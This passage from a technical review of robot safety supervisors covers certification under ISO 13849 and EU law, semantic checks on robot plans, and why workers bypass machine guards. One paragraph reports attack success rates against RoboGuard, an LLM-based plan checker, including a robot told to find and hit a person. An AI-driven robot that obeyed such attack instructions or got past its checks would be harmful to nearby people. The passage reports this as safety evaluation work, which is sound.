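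| The network's own uncertainty, without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10^-2 |

The best argument for calibration is in the last row, where the bound without it is about 17,000 times higher and corresponds to a dangerous failure every 62 hours. The version with one α looks like the better choice for a safety function, because its bound is 50 times lower than the main method's and its median volume is still smaller than the speed model's. But its spheres become very large in difficult moments, so the robot would sometimes stop when the speed model would have let it continue.

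Even the speed model in the first row depends on a neural network. It starts from the position that the network finds in the camera images, so it does not protect against a wrong position.

### How far the bound applies

The 99.999% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. A real workplace could differ from the test in several ways, and the confidence level does not account for those differences.

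In the simulation, the person was within 10 metres of the robot and in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would be too long for PL d, and the bound for someone who worked in the robot's path for the whole hour would be about 2.5 × 10^-5, 25 times the limit. A robot waiter facing a diner across a table is closer to the full-hour case.

The test movements came from one person in a public collection of laboratory recordings. The researchers also removed any movement in which a body part exceeded 2.0 m/s. This made the comparison with the standard's speed model fair, but the bound therefore does not cover sudden fast movements, which are among the hardest to predict.

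The system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. It does not handle people who enter or leave, so it would not yet suit a restaurant or most factories.

It is also slow, taking a median of 66 milliseconds to make a full prediction on a powerful desktop computer, while a new image arrived every 40 milliseconds. The researchers leave guaranteed response times to future work. They also tried the system on a real Franka arm with a single depth camera. The arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but they do not give the number of trials.

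### What PL d requires besides a low failure rate

The calculation covers wrong predictions but not broken equipment. A loose camera cable, a frozen computer or a worn brake can also leave a person unprotected. Engineers add up the failure rates of all the parts that a safety function needs. If the predictions account for 9.5 × 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, only 5 × 10^-8 per hour is left for the cameras, computer, robot controller and brakes together. That is one dangerous failure in about 2,300 years, which is in the range for PL e.

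ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the performance levels, also sorts designs into categories according to what happens when a part fails.

| Category | Main requirement | What a single fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| B | Parts suit the expected conditions | Remove the protection |
| 1 | Well-tried parts and principles | Remove the protection, but less often |
| 2 | The machine tests the safety function at intervals | Remove the protection until the next test |
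| 3 | The design tolerates any single fault | Not remove the protection, although several undetected faults together might |
| 4 | The design also copes with a build-up of undetected faults | Not remove the protection |

Designers usually reach PL d with Category 2 or 3. The prediction system has a single channel without redundant hardware, so Thumm, Frei and colleagues conclude that it cannot satisfy a fault-tolerant category such as Category 3 on its own. They describe their bound as necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The design would also have to meet the requirements described earlier on self-tests, common-cause failure and software errors.

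A second set of cameras and a second computer would protect against hardware faults, but not against wrong predictions if both channels ran the same network. A second channel that assumed the worst case would avoid this problem, but if it could stop the robot on its own, the robot would stop as often as it did without predictions. The most promising arrangement may be to run two different predictors on separate hardware and stop the robot if they disagree, provided that the two predictors rarely fail on the same movements.

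Software errors are harder to deal with. Developers of ordinary safety software specify what each part must do, then review and test the part against that specification. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody can write a complete specification of how a person looks in a camera image. Statistical tests can partly replace such a specification, but only for the conditions they cover.

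For industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025 sets the required performance level (PL) by robot class. Hartmann and colleagues report that Class I covers robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 0.25 m/s, and requires only PL b. Robots that exceed these limits are in Class II and need PL d. PL b allows up to 10^-5 dangerous failures an hour, so the bound from the prediction study would easily meet it. But a robot limited to 0.25 m/s has much less to gain from predictions, which mainly serve to let robots move faster near people.

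### Sensors with a safety certificate

A certified supervisor also needs sensors whose failures the assessor can account for. These are usually safety laser scanners or light curtains, and the IEC 61496 series of standards sets requirements for them. Each device has a known response time and a specified minimum size of object that it must detect. It also tests itself and signals a stop if it finds a fault.

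A scanner detects that something is in a zone, but not whether it is a hand, a face or a cardboard box, so the supervisor must treat every object as a person and allow for the full reach of their arms. The prediction system needs the position of every joint, which scanners cannot supply, and an ordinary depth camera does not come with evidence of how often it fails dangerously.

Until a camera system of this kind has approval, designers can keep the predictions out of the safety function, as in the task-scheduling study by Faroni and colleagues. A certified scanner would enforce the separation distance, and only the planner would use the predictions. The robot would still have to obey the worst-case limits, so the gain would be smaller than if the safety function used the predictions.

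### How EU law treats safety components that learn

To sell such a supervisor in the European Union, a manufacturer must also comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions lists this corrected date, though many articles still give 14 January. The regulation protects consumers as well as workers, so it would cover a restaurant's robot waiter, which ISO 10218 does not cover. It exempts machines designed specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

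The regulation treats software as a safety component if it performs a safety function, its failure endangers people, and its maker sells it separately from the machine. For most machinery, manufacturers can assess compliance themselves. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that require assessment by an independent body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

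The meaning of "self-evolving" in the text is open to argument. The networks of Thumm, Frei and colleagues stop learning before the robot starts work. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that such networks still count as self-evolving because their unpredictability comes from training, whether or not the training continues. A narrower reading covers only software that changes during use. The consultancy's view does not bind the authorities, but a manufacturer would be wise to plan for an independent assessment. Software that only helps the planner and performs no safety function is outside this category on either reading.

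The European Union sets stricter conditions for a supervisor that continues to learn. The manufacturer must fix the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A supervisor that recalculated α from each day's recordings would therefore need firm bounds on how far α could fall. Confidence-aware prediction raises a similar question, because the predicted region shrinks again as trust recovers.

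The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data about its software's safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

A change in July 2026 simplified how machinery rules relate to the EU's AI Act, which has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The amendment moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. AI systems in this section are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the AI Act, as the European Union explains in the amendment. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk prevention organisation, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers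 should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The European Commission must now write the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation's safety annex. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, notes that this change was contentious for a long time. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028, and until then manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards developed for the AI Act. Assessors may therefore have to judge learned safety components for about 18 months after January 2027 before the detailed rules for them apply.

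## Which dangers does a motion supervisor leave?

Even a fully approved supervisor checks only how the robot moves. If someone puts a hand over their cup to refuse more tea and the recogniser infers that they want a refill, the arm can scald them while moving slowly and gently.

### Harmful actions that break no limit

The next table gives four invented examples. In each, the motion passes the supervisor's check.

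| What the robot misreads | What it then does | How someone gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A person reaches out to take a knife, and the robot infers that they want to look at it | Holds the knife still with the blade towards them | They close their hand on the blade |
| A hand over a cup means "no more" | Slowly tilts the kettle | Hot water runs over the hand |
| A person steadies a pan with one finger, and the robot infers that they have taken it | Stands still and opens its gripper | The pan falls on their foot |
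| A person points at a food mixer because it needs cleaning | Presses the start button with a slow fingertip | Someone else has a hand in the bowl |

The harm comes from the person's own grip, from heat, from gravity or from the mixer's motor. The contact limits cover only the energy of the robot's arm, so a lower speed limit would not prevent any of these injuries.

There is some evidence that robots make mistakes of this kind, though it does not show how often they injure people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models in simulation and found that they often made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike. This is harmless when the objects are bowls, but dangerous if the robot picks up drain cleaner instead of water. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a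 real case from workshops in which professional dancers improvised with two robot arms. One arm replayed the wrong recorded movement and came surprisingly close to a table, and an observer pressed the emergency stop. A speed limit does not check whether the robot is replaying the right recording.

### Gaps in the physical check

Other dangers arise when the supervisor has the right limits but lacks information, for example when it has not detected a person. SARA shield calculates reachable sets only for people it is tracking, so it would calculate none for a child hidden by the edge of the table.

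The robot's model of itself may also leave out what it is carrying. If the model ends at the gripper, a 30-centimetre knife extends 5 centimetres beyond the 25-centimetre margin in the UR10e example, and the supervisor would apply the energy limit for a blunt gripper instead of the much lower one for a sharp edge. Researchers often assume they know the shape of every object the robot holds, which is unrealistic for a robot that accepts whatever a diner hands it.

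Contact that people want is harder to deal with. In the study by Benford and colleagues, dancers held, pushed and brushed against the robot arms. While a dancer guided an arm by hand, it locked whenever a joint exceeded the manufacturer's limits on position, speed, acceleration or torque. The dancers found this "freeze" frustrating. They wiggled the arm to find the limit, but never learned to predict it reliably and had to move more slowly. A sudden lock may itself endanger someone moving with the arm or leaning on it. The study is qualitative and involved only a few skilled performers, so it does not show how often such problems occur.

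Better sensors and more complete models would narrow these gaps, but a robot could still pour tea for someone who has refused it.

### When the robot startles someone

A robot can also startle a person into a movement that causes an injury. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied how often an approaching robot arm startles people. Their 29 participants answered quiz questions on a tablet while a Franka Panda arm moved nearby. Occasionally the arm moved straight towards them and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Each person experienced six approaches, had some training with the robot, then experienced the approaches again.

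Two people independently checked the videos for signs of startle and surprise, such as rapid blinking, raised eyebrows, jerking shoulders, a frozen posture or pulling the head away. They agreed well, scoring 0.805 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, a blink could count as a reaction just as a jerk of the shoulders could. The study did not measure how far or how fast anyone's hand moved, which is the information a supervisor would need.

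Kirschner and colleagues left the robot's first approach out of their model because it produced far more reactions than later ones. That is reasonable for a factory worker who sees the same robot every day, but it is a serious omission for a restaurant, where the robot would be approaching many customers for the first time.

The Expectable Motion Unit uses the results to limit the robot's speed. The designer chooses an acceptable frequency of reactions, in this case 15%, and draws a line through the measurements that gives a maximum speed for each distance. The speeds in the follow-up test fit the formula

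v = 0.03 + 1.5 × d

where d is the distance in metres and v is in metres per second. The rule applies within 30 centimetres. The robot then moves at whichever is lowest: the speed its task calls for, this limit, or a separate limit based on injury data. At 10 centimetres the formula gives 0.18 m/s, which is much stricter than the 0.48 m/s that the energy limit allowed SARA shield's arm for blunt contact with a hand.

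Kirschner and colleagues tested the rule on 11 people. Agreement between the two observers was lower this time (0.65), so they report both sets of results.

| Distance from the tablet | Robot speed | Reactions, first observer | Reactions, second observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
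| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

The paper concludes that the method worked for five of the six distances. By the first observer's count it worked for only four, because 19% is above the 15% target. At the closest distance, about 4 centimetres from the person's fingertips, even a speed of 3 centimetres a second did not prevent reactions. The 15% target is also very loose for a safety measure. At that rate, a robot that approached someone 60 times an hour would startle them nine times an hour.

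Distance rules deal with part of this hazard, because the separation formula accounts for a hand moving towards the robot at up to 2.0 m/s, startled or not. But a robot that hands things to people has to come closer than the formula allows and rely on contact limits. Those limits do not cover a startled person who throws their hand against the robot's arm. A startled person can also hit their elbow on a shelf or spill hot coffee without touching the robot.

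A supervisor could make a robot more startling, because protective stops and sudden detours are abrupt changes in motion. Such changes can surprise people, as Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*. The experiment with the Expectable Motion Unit did not test stops or detours.

### Checking what an action means

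Several groups have tried to add a check on the meaning of an action. According to *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), most research on safety around robots concerns the physical space they share with people. Its own method instead enforces rules about the task that people have stated in ordinary language.

RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots directed by language models, turns such rules into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or never. Suppose that a robot can drive to two regions and the second is hazardous. The rule "avoid hazardous areas" becomes

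G ¬goto(region_2)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A program converts all the rules into a finite-state machine and runs the proposed plan through it step by step. The robot carries out the plan only if it ends in an accepted state.

Ravichandran and colleagues found that RoboGuard failed when its language model left out a rule or wrote an unsuitable one. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. In a test on a real robot that had been told to find and hit a person, RoboGuard had no relevant rule at first because the robot's map was empty, but it added one when the robot detected somebody.

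Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built meaning into the control barrier functions themselves. Their system maps and labels the objects in a room, then asks a language model what would be unsafe given what the robot is holding. The answers lead to three kinds of constraint:

- **Position.** A cup of water must not pass above a laptop. The system encloses the laptop and the space above it in a rounded shape, and defines h so that it is negative inside.
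- **Caution.** The robot must approach some objects more slowly. In one demonstration, the permitted rate of approach fell from h² to h²/4, a quarter of the normal rate.
- **Tilt.** A full cup must stay upright. This is only a penalty in the calculation, so the robot can still tilt the cup if other requirements outweigh it. That is a weakness if the cup holds boiling water.

People steered a real Franka arm by remote control, and the researchers recorded how much of the time the arm broke any constraint. Each row in the next table is an average of five runs.

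| Object held and surroundings | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Filter with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

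This is the best measured evidence that a purely geometric filter misses a class of danger. The filter made almost no difference with a candle near balloons. The system was scored against constraints it had generated itself, so the zeros in the last column show that the arm obeyed those constraints but not that the constraints were complete. The scenes were also static, and the researchers assumed that they knew the shape of the held object.

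### Fast and slow layers

A language model is too slow to check every movement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes a two-layer arrangement. A slow layer runs about once a second and reasons about instructions and context. A fast layer, which the survey calls "semantically blind", runs about 100 times a second and corrects commands that would break a physical limit.

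An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre in one second, so the slow layer cannot react to a movement that has already begun. It has to set boundaries in advance for the fast layer to enforce. For example, the system built by Brunke and colleagues uses the language model to set up the constraints, and its filter then runs 45 times a second.

Li and colleagues note that extra computing time can delay a correction until it is too late, and that strict filters block valid actions, so the robot completes a smaller share of its tasks. Their survey also describes lighter checks that block dangerous commands without translating them into logic, but it gives no failure rates for these checks.

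### What LIBERO-Safety measured

The LIBERO-Safety benchmark tests physical and semantic safety separately. It contains 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. In the four physical groups, an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the task without breaking a safety constraint. Cui and colleagues trained eight vision-language-action models on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and π0.5 did best overall. In the fifth group, two other models received a scene and an instruction and had to refuse if the action was dangerous.

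| Test | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, gripping an object by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| π0.5, working with a person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| π0.5, avoiding objects on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| π0.5, avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0, refusing dangerous instructions | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP, refusing dangerous instructions | 56% | 72% | 36% |

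The first row is relevant to handing over a knife, since a robot has to know which part of an object to hold. Success fell by more than half when objects lay at unfamiliar angles, although the robot may simply have fumbled some of those attempts.

In the hardest tests with a hand in the way, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of attempts and succeeded in 51.3%, so it failed without a collision in almost 39%. Among failed attempts across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues found robots that hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or went for the wrong object. A motion supervisor could prevent some of the collisions, but it would not stop a robot from going for the wrong object.

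The easiest refusal tests contained openly harmful instructions, the middle level hid a physical hazard in an ordinary request, and the hardest level depended on subtle details of the scene. RoboBrain2.0 missed four out of five of the hardest cases. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better. A refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Cui and colleagues therefore added harmless instructions in a further test.

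The physical results come from a simulator in which hands follow fixed lines or circles, and nobody flinches, changes their mind or grabs the robot. In the only test on a real robot, a case study, the arm knocked over a bottle without a barrier filter and steered around it with the filter on.

### Does this bring back the dependence on interpretation?

A semantic check is only as reliable as its recognition of the scene. If the system of Brunke and colleagues labelled a cup of water as a sponge, it would let the robot carry the cup over a laptop. A motion supervisor with the correct distances would not detect the error.

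The error rates are also far higher than those of a safety function. Brunke and colleagues tested their language model on more than 50 known constraints, and it found 99% of them after they had adjusted the prompt until the accuracy satisfied them. At that rate, a robot that did 100 tasks a day, each needing one such constraint, would do about one of them without the protection. Only 60% of the constraints the model proposed were correct, and the rest were unnecessary. Both this system and RoboGuard used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so current error rates are probably lower, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave one missed constraint in 10,000.

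A semantic check need not repeat the recogniser's mistakes about intent. For example, the rule "no water above a laptop" depends on what the objects are, not on what the person wants. But the check and the recogniser would both fail if they relied on the same wrong map or object label.

Fixed rules can also prevent some of the dangers in the first table without a language model. A robot can always hand over a knife with the handle first. It can keep its gripper closed until a force sensor shows that the other person is carrying the weight, and a guard on the mixer can prevent it from starting while the bowl is open. Engineers can test these rules much like a speed limit because they are based on measurable conditions. The tea remains a problem because the robot should pour it only if the person wants it. The robot could ask first, or pour only into a cup with no hand near it.

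A semantic layer, like recognised intent, is safest when it can only tighten the motion supervisor's limits. If the layer misses a hazard, those limits still apply.

### Do people rely on supervisors too much?

People who know that a robot will stop for them may take less care, though there is little direct evidence of this for robots with safety supervisors. In the dance workshops, the performers grew more comfortable over two months. By the end, one guided an arm with her eyes closed while another turned her back on the moving arm beside her. This could reflect growing reliance, but the performers were professionals used to physical risk, and two colleagues stood ready at the emergency stops.

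People's impressions may also be a poor guide to how well a robot protects them. Lopez and colleagues gave a robot four styles of movement by combining two speeds with two distances. All four used the same collision-avoidance method. Non-expert participants rated the robot on scales such as "aggressive" to "gentle", and the style significantly changed how acceptable they found it. The study measured opinions, so it does not show whether people were less careful around the robot when it moved in the style they liked best.

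### Why people bypass safeguards

There is more evidence on bypassing, but it concerns machines in general. In a 2006 report by the German accident insurers, about 1,000 experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had safeguards that were permanently or temporarily bypassed. According to DGUV, people did this to simplify or speed up their work, among other reasons. A survey from 2019 to 2022 put the share at more than a quarter. The lower figure does not prove an improvement, because the earlier study covered metalworking companies and DGUV opened the later one to all industries.

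EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that tampering with protective devices causes an estimated 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some fatal. The survey also found a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance of frequent tampering and the resulting accidents. Workers seem to underestimate the danger. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) notes that most people at affected machines know about the tampering, but few feel at greater risk.

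These figures are estimates by safety specialists, not counts from inspections. DGUV recruited the 839 participants in the newer survey through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people with an interest in the problem may have been more likely to answer. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. In *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland*, machine operators said that 4.9% of protective devices were temporarily bypassed, while safety experts and engineers said 23%. The Polish survey received no reply from 414 of the 500 companies contacted.

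None of these surveys measures how often people switch off a robot's supervisor because it stops the robot too often. The risk is plausible, since a supervisor that interrupts work all day gives people the same reason to defeat it. A fixed protective zone like the one in the SARA shield experiments leaves the arm almost idle when people work close by, and few managers would accept that for long.

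However, a supervisor does not have to slow people down. In a test by Brunke and colleagues, operators steering a robot arm by remote control to collect training data completed 132 tasks an hour with the semantic filter and 120 without it. Constraint violations fell from 5% of the time to none. The test covered only one bottle-moving task, but it suggests that a filter that makes small corrections can help the person using it.

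Designers also need to consider work outside normal operation. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) explains that people often defeat safeguards because a machine offers no safe way to set it up, adjust it or clear a fault, and that this happens on new machines too. A technician freeing a jammed gripper has to stand close to an arm that can still move. If the supervisor can only block all movement or be switched off, many technicians will switch it off. A slow maintenance mode that keeps the contact limits active would give them another option.
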